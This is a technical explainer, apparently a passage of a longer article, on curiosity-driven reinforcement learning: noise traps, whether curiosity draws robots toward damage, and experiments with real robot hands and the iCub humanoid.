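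For the light, z can hold the reading. The error is then zero because the model reproduces the reading exactly, and the leakage term is zero because the reading doesn't depend on what the robot did. The drawer's contents do follow from opening it. If z holds the contents, the leakage term is positive, and if z leaves them out, the error is positive. The robot therefore keeps earning a reward for opening the drawer until the model can predict the contents without z.

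In the maze with four movable blocks, the agent with hindsight got past them all under every kind of noise, including the pixels that appeared when it did nothing. In *Montezuma's Revenge* with commands that sometimes failed, it discovered most of the rooms. When the commands always worked, hindsight did not reduce performance. Jarrett and colleagues also report far better scores in *Bank Heist*, but this is weaker evidence because getting stuck in that game can raise the score. A wider comparison on ten difficult games also mostly favoured hindsight, but with only one run per game.

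The guarantee that the reward fades assumes that the networks can represent the truth. In practice, another network has to estimate the leakage from a limited batch of examples, and its estimate tends to be too low even when it is perfectly trained. The drawer's reward may therefore fall before the model has learned what is inside. The published tests do not measure how often this happens.

### Does random network distillation avoid the problem?

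Random network distillation, a novelty bonus that Burda and colleagues proposed in 2018, has a reputation for avoiding noisy televisions because its predictor learns to copy a fixed network rather than forecast what will happen next. This argument works for the flickering light, which has only two states, so the predictor soon learns both and the bonus disappears. It works much less well for static. Even a screen of 8 by 8 black or white pixels can show about 18 billion billion different pictures. The predictor does not need to see them all, since neural networks generalize, but it may need a very large sample before its error on new static becomes small.

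Later tests support this. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the button with random photographs trapped agents using random network distillation, and suggest that the method stays vulnerable when the trap contains many new images. In the maze with movable blocks, Jarrett and colleagues found that the method coped with drifting blocks but did badly when taking no action produced random pixels. With the portable television, Le and colleagues found that it gave its highest rewards for white noise and did worse than using no curiosity. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports that the method also failed in grid worlds with a noisy television, though in the hardest of these an agent without curiosity failed as well.

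*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows the size of the effect most clearly. Its simulated maze had four rooms, one of which added a random number to the agent's observations. An agent with random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as a goal-directed agent, which heads for whatever most resembles its goal. This continued even after it had found the goal. The noise wasted this agent's time but did not trap it, and its success rate, which was 90% without noise, fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-directed agent. The agent with random network distillation also received a reward for reaching the goal, weighted twice as heavily as its novelty bonus, so the test is weak evidence about a robot that runs on curiosity alone.

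In a sense, the novelty bonus was working correctly in that room, because every new random number produced a state that the agent had never been in. Viteri and colleagues make a similar point about visit counts with an imaginary machine that has a display of random digits and colours and an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At the start, an agent can either keep the display running or find out whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the display stays dark. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it has nothing to learn from watching it. Over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes their count-based bonus chooses the display.

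### What the repairs cost

Hou and colleagues compared several of these rewards in the Mountain Car test described earlier, with and without the control that triggers noise. Coverage is the share of positions and speeds that the agent reached:

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
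| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |

Learning progress lost the least to noise, but without noise it covered much less than the ensemble. Learning progress may give up too early on parts of the problem that are slow to learn, though the experiment did not test for that. Its 6-point lead under noise is also uncertain, because its own results varied by about 15 points over five runs.

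Aleatoric subtraction did worst in this paper, which proposes a rival method, but best in the noisy games of the paper that introduced it. Such reversals are common in this literature, and tuning is one likely reason. Mavor-Parker and colleagues used different settings for the noise terms in the rooms and in the two games. Someone preparing a robot would have to choose these settings before knowing how noisy its surroundings were.

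The methods are easier to rank by how much computation they need. Aleatoric subtraction adds one output to an existing network, and learning progress monitoring adds one network. Hindsight needs one network to produce the code and another to estimate the leakage. An ensemble multiplies the computation for the dynamics model by the number of members, and exact information gain takes too much computation for most large networks.

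For a robot, the amount of experience a method needs probably matters more than the amount of computing. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, learning progress monitoring began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed about 50 million. At twenty readings a second, a robot would have to move continuously for eleven and a half days to take 20 million steps, and for almost a month to take 50 million. Even a method that eventually works may put a lot of pointless wear on the robot in that time.

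All the tests in this section were run in software, on games, grid worlds, simulated mazes and images of digits. The researchers usually added the noise themselves, and it was either plainly present or absent. A real gripper has slightly noisy sensors, slightly unreliable motors and a model that is slightly too simple, all at once. The results are evidence that some curiosity rewards resist noise much better than raw prediction error, but they do not establish which would work best on a robot.

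### Breakage can be learnable

Even if one of these repairs worked perfectly and the robot were rewarded only for what it could learn, it might still be rewarded for breaking a glass. Where each splinter lands is random, but a model can learn that a glass pushed off a table reliably falls and shatters, and that the robot can then no longer pick it up.

In an invented example, the error for the first broken glass is 4. The scatter of the splinters accounts for 1, and practice can remove the other 3. Learning progress would then give a total reward of 3 for breaking glasses, compared with 1 for opening the drawer. The repair correctly removes the reward for the splinters, but breaking glasses still brings three times the reward of opening the drawer.

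Le and colleagues found a hint of this in a simulated task where an agent has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. An agent without curiosity scored 78 out of 100 on average. Adding random network distillation cut this to 25, with large differences between runs. The researchers attributed the drop to the agent being drawn to dangerous states that were hard to predict. Adding a memory that reduces the reward for familiar kinds of surprise raised the score to 71, still slightly below that of the agent without curiosity. The intrinsic reward still included no penalty for stepping in lava.

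## Does curiosity push a robot toward damage?

The argument that curiosity pushes a robot toward damage starts with how little time a learner usually spends in dangerous states, where an accident tends to cut the visit short. The learner therefore has little data about these states and predicts them badly, so the intrinsic reward for visiting them stays high. Meanwhile, the reward for safe activities falls as the learner gets used to them, until the dangerous states offer the most reward.

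Suppose a robot arm has spent 10,000 steps in the middle of a table and 25 at the edge, where it could push a cup off. If its novelty bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of steps spent in an area, it receives about 0.01 for another step in the middle and 0.2 for one at the edge, twenty times as much. The bonuses would become equal after another 9,975 steps at the edge. An agent in a video game can take that many risky steps without physical damage, but the arm would break too many cups.

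Physical contact is also hard to predict. The force on a fingertip is zero until it touches something, and then it can jump within a fraction of a second. In *ContactExplorer*, which presents a method for training robot hands, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out that these jumps make force-based novelty signals noisy and unstable. A model that places the table a few millimetres too low will predict no force when the finger hits it. If the reward is the squared prediction error, hitting the table with a force of 3 newtons (N), about the weight of a 300-gram object, earns 9. Hitting it at 9 N earns 81, so three times the force earns nine times the reward.

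The weak step is the assumption that danger stays unfamiliar. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports a test in a simulated task, FormulaOne, that replaced a danger score with the novelty bonus from random network distillation. The bonus stayed small throughout training, yet by the end every run had exceeded its limit on harm. The learner may have grown used to dangerous situations, or the bonus may have missed the hazards because it was computed only from the learner's readings of its own body. The researchers did not check whether the harmful steps were the novel ones, and the result can't settle whether danger stays unfamiliar.

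A curious robot earns a reward for prediction error, but some engineers treat the same error as a sign of possible danger. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system in which a high prediction error lowers the amount of predicted danger the system tolerates before an expert takes over. For example, if the tolerance were 0.8 on a familiar road and 0.2 on an unfamiliar one, a predicted danger of 0.5 would trigger a takeover only on the unfamiliar road.

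### Dancing with skulls

The early evidence comes from video games. In their 2018 work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues plotted the novelty bonus over one episode of *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player passed through 17 rooms. Danger often raised the bonus, which spiked four times when the player lost a life and eight times when it narrowly escaped an enemy. Other spikes came when the player passed an obstacle or picked something up. The largest came from a harmless event at the end, when the player first touched a torch.

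Burda and colleagues also found that their agents often went on playing with deadly objects after collecting all the points they could reliably get. The agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off bridges that kept disappearing. Something similar happened in *Pitfall!*, another game. The researchers called this "dancing with skulls" and tentatively suggested that it happens because dangerous states are hard to get into, so an agent's past experience contains few of them.

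This is the closest the game research comes to observing the effect directly, but it rests on watching agents play, with no counts and no comparison. Novelty from movement or change could also explain the behavior, since the skull, the gates and the bridges all move or change. A player jumping over a moving skull keeps producing new arrangements of player and skull, which would earn a bonus even if the skull were harmless. Putting a harmless object on the same path would show whether the danger itself matters.

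The dance also takes skill, because an agent that died on every jump could not keep it up. If the agents were attracted to either, it was probably more to coming close to death than to dying, which would fit the eight spikes for escapes against four for deaths. A robot with the same attraction could still have frequent accidents. If it made one risky movement every two seconds and misjudged one in a thousand, it would have an accident about every half hour.

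### Why curious players often avoided dying

A large-scale study of curiosity by Burda and colleagues, from the same year, seems to have found the opposite. They rewarded agents only for prediction error and removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, because that signal reveals part of the task. If death ends all future reward, any agent that earns positive rewards has a reason to stay alive, and in some games staying alive is most of what it takes to score well. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score.

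Without the signal, death became an ordinary transition from one screen to another. The agents had reason to avoid it only if the next screen was boring. It usually was, because dying sent the player back to the start of the game, where the model already predicted nearly everything. In *Breakout*, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, while running out of lives restores the full wall that the agent has seen many times, so the agents learned to keep the ball in play. In a version of *Pong* with curious agents on both sides, the rallies grew so long that they eventually broke the software running the game.

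This protection can be strong. Suppose an agent deep in a game earns 0.1 per step from new sights, the familiar opening earns it 0.02 per step, and replaying the opening takes 200 steps. If the agent dies, it loses 200 × (0.1 − 0.02) = 16 in curiosity reward. It can learn about this loss from experience because it can die thousands of times.

The two findings are compatible, because an agent that jumps over the skull and survives gets the novelty of the near miss without replaying the opening.

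### A broken robot does not go back to the start

When the player died in the games, it returned undamaged to a familiar place, without anyone having to intervene.

A robot hand with a snapped tendon gets no such reset. If it can no longer move, it loses all the reward it could have collected later, which is far more than 16. In principle, that should make it more careful than any game player, but a curious learner has to experience a loss to learn how large it is. The game agents learned to avoid death by dying often, and a hand that breaks permanently can't use what it learned on a later attempt.

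Partial damage may even reverse the effect, because it can make the robot's body less familiar, whereas death made the game more familiar. A hand with a slack tendon still moves, but differently from what the robot's model predicts, so movements the robot had mastered become surprising again. A repair could do the same if the new part behaves differently from the old one.

The protection also covers only the player. When a robot breaks a glass, it stays where it is, and the broken pieces give it something new to look at. Nothing in the game results suggests that curiosity would discourage it from breaking things. A person could restore something like the game's reset by clearing up, putting out a new glass and moving the arm back to its starting position, but they would be doing by hand what a simulator does automatically.

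### Lava, ice and an agent that stayed in its corner

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested curious agents in a small grid world where lava squares were fatal and ended the episode, and ice squares made movement unpredictable. The agent started in a corner and had to leave through a gap between walls and lava. It could then reach a larger area by a short route over the ice or a longer, reliable one.

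The researchers compared two rewards for gaining knowledge, a novelty bonus and information gain, with a reward for competence called empowerment, which measures the agent's control over what happens next. On ordinary floor, the agent can go forward, turn left or turn right, and each action leads to a different state, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. On ice so slippery that all three actions lead to the same random outcomes, its empowerment would be zero.

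Over 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it often died because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment never died, because it never left its starting state. Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone. The agent with the combined reward explored most of the grid, avoided places it could not control once it had recognized them, and had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

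A second set of agents, which had to learn their own description of the grid from images, showed a similar but weaker pattern. With empowerment alone, the agent now explored its corner room but still did not get through the gap. Adding empowerment to information gain helped less than before. In other grids without randomness, agents rewarded for empowerment settled in open areas away from obstacles, a habit that would be safe for a robot but would teach it little.

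The agents in this grid probably died mainly because the ice attracted them and the lava was nearby. The lava itself probably had little attraction, since it always ends the episode and an agent soon has nothing more to learn from it. A curious robot practising on a wet floor at the top of a staircase would have the same problem. The experiment is small, with five runs per reward for the first kind of agent, and an agent that died simply started again.

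### How hard does a curious hand hit?

Force matters a great deal for a robot that touches things, but lava squares have no equivalent of it. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues measured force directly in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand that is prone to wear because its 20 motors pull on tendons. They trained it in a simulator and then in reality, with a single block to touch. The hand received 20 commands a second and had touch sensors on its fingertips.

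Huang and colleagues defined impact as the rise in force from one step to the next:

m = max(0, force at the next step − force now)

A robot hand that has to push a heavy object with 20 N can reach that force in one step or build it up over several seconds. The sudden push is more likely to break something. A limit on the motors' strength would either allow both pushes or block both, and it would also rule out jobs that need a brief strong push, such as turning a stiff lever.

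The hand lost reward for each impact according to this formula:

r_penalty = −(1 − a(m)) · m, where a(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(λ₁(m − λ₂)))

Here a(m) is the acceptability of an impact, close to 1 for a light tap and 0 for a hard blow. Acceptability falls to a half at an impact of λ₂, and λ₁ controls how sharply it falls. Both were 2 in the experiments. For an impact of 1 N, a(m) is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, so the penalty is −0.12. For 5 N, a(m) is 1/(1 + e⁶) = 0.0025, so the penalty is −4.99, about 42 times as large for an impact five times as hard. Reaching 5 N in five steps of 1 N takes a quarter of a second and brings a total penalty of only −0.60.

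Ideally the curve would give the real probability of damage, but Huang and colleagues had too little data on damage to estimate that, so they chose the curve by hand.

In the first simulated experiment, the hand had no task and was rewarded only for curiosity. Three groups of five neural networks learned to predict its joint positions, joint speeds and sense of touch, with one group for each. The hand earned more reward when their predictions had given the actual outcome a lower probability. With this reward alone, the largest impact in an attempt was typically between 5 and 15 N. When the researchers added the penalty, the largest impact fell to between 0 and 5 N.

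These figures leave out attempts in which the hand touched nothing, so they measure how hard it hit but not how often. When general curiosity was combined with the penalty, the hand touched little and mostly tried out interesting postures. Low impacts can therefore mean that a hand has learned to be gentle or that it is mostly doing something other than touching.

The higher range, 5 to 15 N, shows that curiosity alone did not restrain the hand, but not that the hand preferred hard contact. A simulated hand trained only to press the block, without any curiosity, also hit it hard, and random movements of the real hand often produced impacts above 5 N. To measure the effect of curiosity itself, researchers would have to compare a curious hand with a random one that touched the block equally often.

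### Why the penalty alone taught the hand to touch nothing

In the next simulated task, pressing the block with more than 5 N earned the hand a reward of 1 and ended the attempt. Without the penalty, the hand quickly learned to do this, but it pressed roughly. With the penalty and no curiosity, it learned to avoid all contact.

The numbers above help to explain why. If one fingertip presses the block and goes straight to 5 N, the hand gets 1 − 4.99 = −3.99. If the force builds up in five steps, it gets 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. If it does nothing, it gets zero. The gradual press is best, but an untrained hand is unlikely to find it early. Its first touches are clumsy and each is penalized, so it learns to avoid contact. Once it stops touching the block, it gathers no data that could correct this.

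General curiosity did not solve the problem, because a hand with this many joints can learn plenty by moving its fingers in the air, where there is no penalty.

Huang and colleagues then made the block "fragile". An impact above 3 N broke it and ended the attempt with a reward of −0.5, while success now earned 5. To succeed, the hand had to build up more than 5 N without any single rise of more than 3 N. Even the hand without an impact penalty failed to learn the task, because breaking the block a few times early on was enough to make it avoid the block.

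Like the agent that stayed in its corner, a robot hand that never touches anything causes no damage but learns no skills. An operator who counted only broken blocks could mistake this inactivity for careful handling.

### Curiosity about the penalty itself

Adding curiosity about the penalty solved the problem. A separate group of five networks learned to predict the size of the penalty, and the hand could earn a reward when their predictions were wrong.

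Paying the full reward for such mistakes would have brought back the original problem. A 5 N blow costs 4.99, so a surprise worth 6 would more than pay for it. Huang and colleagues rejected this version because it would make a hard impact acceptable whenever the networks thought it improbable enough. They chose the bonus so that penalty and curiosity together came to

combined reward = a′ · surprise + (1 − a′) · r_penalty

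where a′ is the acceptability of the penalty, close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. The hand therefore earns curiosity reward mainly for gentle contact. For a hard blow it gets almost the full penalty, however surprising the blow was. There is no bonus when the penalty is zero, so waving the fingers in the air earns nothing.

The table uses the real hand's settings for a′ (2 and 1.5) and applies the same curve to the size of the penalty. Every case uses an assumed surprise of 3.

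| Impact | Penalty | Surprise plus penalty | a′ | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N | −0.12 | 2.88 | 0.94 | 2.81 |
| 2 N | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.73 | 1.92 |
| 3 N | −2.64 | 0.36 | 0.09 | −2.12 |
| 5 N | −4.99 | −1.99 | 0.001 | −4.98 |

If the surprise reward and the penalty were simply added, a 3 N impact, the most the fragile block could withstand, would still give a small positive reward. The weighting makes that reward clearly negative but hardly changes the reward for a light touch.

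In the simulator, the hand with this reward learned to press the ordinary block gently, and about as quickly as a hand with no penalty. It was the only version that learned both tasks well. The designers still had to decide how much penalty to tolerate. A higher tolerance made the tasks easier to learn but led to harder impacts on average.

The researchers ran each version three times on the real hand, for 25,000 steps (about 21 minutes of movement) per run. The curiosity reward started only after 8,000 steps, when the predictions had become more accurate. The hand rewarded for curiosity about the penalty learned faster than the others, with smaller impacts than a hand trained on the task alone. It also learned the fragile task more consistently. The hand rewarded for general curiosity kept exploring its own complicated movements and struggled with the simple press.

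### What one hand and one block can show

These tests on a single robot hand show that curiosity does not by itself make contact gentle, that a penalty can stop a robot from learning, and that curiosity about the right thing can get it learning again. They don't show how common these effects are. Other robots, other objects or a different curve might give different results, and three 21-minute runs provide little evidence about rare accidents.

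The real block was foam with a force sensor attached. Nothing actually broke; "breaking" was a rule that ended the attempt. Huang and colleagues wanted to reduce wear, but they measured force, and 21 minutes is too short to tell whether a gentler hand lasts longer.

The penalty also applies only to sudden rises in force. A fingertip that adds 0.5 N at every step reaches 20 N in two seconds, for a total penalty of 0.95. A single 2 N tap receives a slightly larger penalty, even though the squeeze would ruin a ripe strawberry and the tap would not. Huang and colleagues suggest that future versions could penalize total force as well. Because the sensors were on the fingertips, a blow with a knuckle presumably would not have been penalized.

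More recent methods reward touch in other ways, and some give a robot more reason to press hard than others. *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation* (2021) adds up the force over an attempt and, once the total passes a threshold, gives a reward until the attempt ends. A hard blow passes the threshold sooner than a light touch and so earns the reward for longer, but more force after that gains nothing. The method from Liu and colleagues instead counts which finger has touched which part of an object. Once a touch is firm enough to register, pressing harder earns no extra reward for novelty, but the count doesn't discourage it either.

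Iten and colleagues found that their simulated gripper rarely engaged with an object unless its curiosity extended to touch. They warn that seeking contact does not ensure safe forces, and they did not test fragile objects. Discouraging contact would have removed both the risk and the benefit of touching objects.

### Is damage the attraction or a side effect?

None of these curiosity rewards includes a term for damage, so a robot that follows them does not seek damage for its own sake. It may still cause damage because the breakage itself is surprising, as with the shattering glass, or because damage comes with some other experience the robot is seeking, as with the ice beside the lava.

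Most of the evidence suggests that damage is a side effect of curiosity, or that curiosity takes no account of danger. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studied a related family of learners, which have no task and try to acquire many distinct skills that cover as much ground as possible. Each learner gained a point for every safe square it visited and lost one for every unsafe square. One existing method, METRA, controlled a simulated four-legged robot and scored 1,179 on a map where the hazards were holes, but −1,247 on a map where only a limited area counted as safe.

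COLLIE, which uses human labels of good and bad behaviour, scored 1,149 and 362 on the same maps. With the holes, this guidance made no real difference, which would be odd if METRA had been strongly drawn to hazards. METRA seems to have spread out in all directions and done badly where most directions were unsafe. This is weaker evidence about robots that seek surprise, because METRA rewards covering ground and the hazards were only marked regions in a simulator.

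A learning objective that neither favors nor avoids damage can still lead to it. If the objective is to collect distinct skills, falling over counts as one more skill. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), which describes skill discovery on real robots, adds safety constraints for this reason.

Researchers could test this directly by offering a robot two objects that are equally hard to predict. One would crumble when the robot pressed it, and the other would pop open and then close again. If the robot went to both equally often, it would be drawn to surprise, and the damage would be incidental. If it kept returning to the crumbled one, the lasting change might be adding to the attraction, because the pieces are new objects to explore. They could then replace the crumbled object after every attempt and see whether the preference disappeared.

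What a designer should do would depend on whether damage is a side effect of the experience the robot seeks or the experience itself. If it is a side effect, the robot can often get the same experience more safely, from a softer block or a patch of ice far from the lava. If the robot is rewarded for the experience of shattering a glass, there is no safer substitute, so the designer has to either remove the glass or penalize breaking it, which risks producing a robot that touches nothing.

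## What has happened when curious learners ran on real robots?

Few curious learners have explored on physical robots, and most of those that did had some protection from the start. The first may have been a controller that turned the head of a robot called SAIL back and forth in 2002. Its reward was the error of a model learning to reconstruct what the robot sensed. *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* (Frank, Leitner and colleagues, 2014) reviews this and other early experiments, and points out that all of them greatly simplified what the robot could do.

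In a playground experiment published in 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner let a Sony AIBO, a robotic dog, explore a playroom with learning progress as its reward. According to Frank and colleagues, this was the first use of learning progress on a physical robot. The dog chose from a set of ready-made behaviours instead of controlling its motors directly, so it could do only as much harm as those behaviours allowed. It looked only one step ahead and picked 30% of its actions at random. The random actions make the result harder to interpret, because curiosity played no part in choosing them.

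Later robots had similar limits. A Katana arm learned to build a tower without any reward for stacking, but its designers had already programmed the movements for picking up and putting down. A LEGO arm that learned to reach had only one joint. These simplifications made learning feasible and also limited the damage.

### The iCub and its protective layer

Frank and colleagues wanted a curious learner to control many joints of the iCub, a complicated humanoid robot whose motors move some joints through cables. They warn that a controller that does not deliberately avoid self-collisions and impossible cable lengths "can and will break the iCub's cables", which disables the robot.

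They therefore put a layer of software called MoBeE between the learner and the motors. MoBeE keeps a geometric model of the robot and updates it constantly from the sensors in the joints. It uses the model to calculate imaginary forces that push the robot away from collisions, joint limits and cable lengths it cannot reach. The robot then moves according to

M · q̈ + C · q̇ + K · (q − q*) = sum of the constraint forces

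where q is the current pose, q* is the pose the learner has asked for, and the dots stand for speed and acceleration. M, C and K are the mass, damping and spring stiffness. In effect, a spring pulls the robot towards the requested pose while the constraints push back. Once the robot stops moving, only the spring term is left on the left-hand side. For a single joint with K = 2, a constraint force of 10 would stop the joint 5 degrees short of its target. The learner can therefore ask for any pose it likes, because MoBeE limits how far the robot actually goes.

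In the first experiment, the learner controlled three shoulder joints and the elbow of one arm. Each joint had three positions, which gives 3⁴ = 81 poses. The learner could try to move from each pose to 16 neighbouring ones, so it had 1,296 moves to learn about. Its only reward was information gain, calculated from a count of where each move had ended. Every count started with one imaginary failure and one imaginary success. Frank and colleagues worked out how the reward would then fall for three kinds of move:

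| Attempt | Move that reaches its target | Move that always ends in the same wrong pose | Move that ends somewhere new each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0201 | 0.0487 | 0.0487 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0196 | 0.0345 |
| 3 | 0.0052 | 0.0103 | 0.0283 |

The reward fades in every column, so the learner should not get stuck forever. But it fades more slowly when something blocks the move. By the third attempt, a blocked move earns twice as much as one that works, and an unpredictable move earns more than five times as much.

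The curious learner tried all the moves sooner than a learner that always chose the least-tried one, and it explored much better than one that moved at random. But after 4,000 moves, it had repeated a few of them far more often than the rest. These were the moves that ran the arm into its constraints, such as the cable limits in the shoulder.

This is direct evidence from hardware that a curious robot can keep returning to the limits of its body, even when the reward is information gain, which resists noise. But the protective layer may have caused part of the attraction. The blocked moves earned extra reward because MoBeE kept the arm from reaching where the learner had sent it. Without MoBeE, the arm might have gone where it was sent and overstretched a cable, with no prediction error until the cable snapped. An unprotected iCub might therefore have visited its limits less often and still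 broken sooner. Any safety layer that overrides a curious learner's commands could create the same attraction, because the learner cannot predict the overrides at first.

### Two days in front of a table

In the second experiment, Frank and colleagues put the iCub in front of a work table and gave it three learners, one for each arm and one for the torso. A single learner would have had 531,441 combinations of joint positions to explore, far too many to try on a real robot.

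An arm could reach all its poses when the torso was upright, but the same command could bring the hand up against the table when the torso leaned forward. None of the three learners had access to what the others were doing, so this outcome looked random to the arm's learner, like the light that somebody in the next room was switching on a schedule. These moves earned the slowly fading rewards in the last column of the table above, and the robot chose them much more often than other moves. Over 18,000 moves, it alternated between testing the limits of its arms and reaching for the table.

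Frank and colleagues report that the robot often touched the table. However, MoBeE was meant to push the hands away from the table, and the low poses put a hand or elbow within 2 cm of it, so some of the reported touches may have been near misses.

The two experiments lasted about 12 and 50 hours, much longer than most others on physical robots. The paper reports no damage, but it doesn't report how often MoBeE intervened or how hard it had to push. The robot also moved slowly, making about one move every eleven seconds if the 4,000 moves filled the 12 hours.

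The time spent at the limits may also have been useful. Frank and colleagues argue, though they did not test it, that if a designer replaced the curiosity reward with a task, a planner using the learned model would avoid moves with unpredictable outcomes. The robot would then stay away from the table, because it had spent enough time there to learn that moves near it are unpredictable.

### A fault that earned a reward

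In *Learning tactile skills through curious exploration*, Pape, Oddo and colleagues (2012) used a single robot finger with three joints, two motors and a small array of touch sensors in its tip. The finger could reach a block covered with plastic, paper or denim, and had eight possible motor commands, each lasting a third of a second.

The learner practised five skills at once, each meant to produce a different kind of touch signal. It was rewarded mainly for how much its skills were changing, a measure similar to learning progress except that it counts getting worse as well as getting better. On coarse denim, the skills stabilised after about 65 short episodes, and the finger had learned to move freely, tap the surface and slide along it. With these skills, it later learned to tell the five surfaces apart much faster than a finger that started without them.

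After the skills had stabilised, faulty position readings left the finger stuck a few times. While it was stuck, its sensors kept producing the same kind of signal. The reward rose, and the learner began to practise behaviour that reliably produced this signal. At the end of each episode, the equipment moved the finger to a new starting position, the readings returned to normal, and the learner gradually lost the behaviour.

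This incident confirms on real hardware that a curious robot can be rewarded for malfunctioning. The malfunction did no harm, mainly because each episode lasted no more than about eight seconds. A robot exploring for hours without a reset would have had much more time to learn to get stuck.

Parts of the finger also wore out. Pape and colleagues report that the soft covering of the fingertip got stuck inside the sensors after intensive use. Partly because of this and general wear, they used only the three most reliable of the 16 sensor channels. The cables stretched too, and the learner had to adapt. A run of 100 episodes involved at most about 14 minutes of movement.

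### An arm that moves towards uncertainty

The robots described so far had no task while they explored. Bechtle, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Curious iLQR*, gave a seven-jointed Sawyer arm both a task and a reason to explore. It had to reach a target, and it planned each movement using a learned model that also estimated its own uncertainty. Leaving out smaller terms, the plan minimized

expected cost + (σ/2) · variance of the cost

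When σ is positive, uncertainty counts against a plan and the robot is cautious. Bechtle and colleagues made σ negative, so that uncertainty counted in a plan's favour and the robot was curious. Suppose one movement has an expected cost of 9 and no variance, and another has an expected cost of 10 and a variance of 4. With σ = −1, the second scores 10 − 2 = 8, and the arm chooses it despite its higher expected cost. With σ = 1, the second scores 12, and the arm chooses the first.

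The uncertainty estimate included measurement noise as well as lack of data, so this method is not fully protected against the noisy-TV problem. The experiments were too short for that to matter much. On the real arm, the researchers ran three trials for each of four targets and stopped a trial after eight attempts if the arm had not come within 10 cm of the target. The curious arm needed 3.5 attempts on average, compared with 5.9 for the same method without curiosity. When both then used what they had learned to reach for new targets, the curious arm missed by 26 cm on average and the other by 70 cm.

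Bechtle and colleagues report no damage and describe no special safeguard. The curious arm made only about 40 attempts in these reaching tests, too few to show whether it needed a safeguard.

### Physical robots in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies make more use of simulation. Some use it to prepare a robot for exploring, and others do all the exploring in it. In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested an exploration method on a Franka arm and a Jackal, a wheeled vehicle. They rewarded the robots for collecting data about physical quantities such as mass and friction, and corrected for the influence of quantities that could not be inferred from the data. Before either robot explored in reality, the researchers trained its policy and dynamics model in simulation "to prevent catastrophic failure". Exploration ended once uncertainty and prediction error were low enough.

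The arm had to work out the properties of three cubes and then balance them in a stack. It succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 8% for a version that sought information about every quantity at once. The vehicle had to reach a goal with a broken wheel axle, while towing a cart full of rocks, and in a forest. It reached the goal more often with this method than with any other. With several of the other methods, it often crashed because their estimates of its physical properties were wrong. One exploration method made the vehicle wobble, which taught it little and could lead to collisions. Yu and colleagues report success rates for six trials in each setting, but not what the crashes did to the vehicle.

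*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* goes further towards learning on the robot itself. One process collects data in the real world while another trains the policy on movements generated by a learned model. For safety, the method limits the predicted long-run cost of every skill.

In other cases, only the finished skills reach a physical robot. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) trained a four-legged robot in simulation and then transferred the skills to hardware. This shows that skills discovered without a task can work on a real robot, but it provides no evidence about what happens while a real robot discovers them.

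Some well-known results on curious robots come only from simulation. *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind study, used simulated versions of two real robots, a JACO arm with a three-fingered gripper and OP3, a humanoid with 20 joints. The reward was prediction error. Over about 100,000 episodes, the arm learned to lift cubes, balance them on their edges and pick up two at once. The humanoid learned to stand on one foot, sit down and catch itself after leaping backwards.

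The humanoid learned to catch itself, a useful skill that nobody had rewarded directly. This suggests that curiosity can lead to some kinds of careful movement, but Groth and colleagues do not say how often the humanoid fell while learning. They also found that the skills did not last. Once the arm could lift a cube reliably, the reward for lifting it shrank, and new behaviour, such as moving the cube out of the workspace, replaced lifting. A real robot could therefore lose a safe habit because it had become predictable.

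### How collisions wear out gearboxes

The best account of wear comes from a robot that was not driven by curiosity. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) studied how a damaged robot can find a new way to do its job. One robot, an arm with eight joints, had to drop a ball into a bin. The standard search they compared with their own method started from random joint angles and often made the arm hit itself.

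Cully and colleagues explain that a single self-collision is unlikely to break the robot, but hundreds can wear out its gearboxes. When the arm hits itself, each motor keeps pushing for a while before it detects that it cannot move. The standard search needed 210 runs of about 30 attempts each, or about 6,300 in all. If one in ten had ended in a collision, the arm would have hit itself about 630 times.

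To avoid this, the researchers tried each movement in a simulator first. If the simulated arm hit itself, they gave the movement a low score and did not run it on the real arm. This protected the gearboxes, so the experiment cannot show how quickly they would have failed without the simulator check. The approach needs a simulator that can predict the collision, which is much easier when an arm hits itself than when it hits an unfamiliar object.

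### What the record can support

The table summarizes the main cases in which a robot explored on real hardware, including the Shadow hand from the previous section:

| Robot and study | Intrinsic reward | Length | Protection | Reported trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBO dog (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner) | Learning progress | Not in Frank and colleagues' account | Ready-made behaviours | None in that account |
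| iCub humanoid (Frank and colleagues) | Information gain | About 12 and 50 hours | Layer that pushed the robot away from its limits | No damage; repeated returns to the limits |
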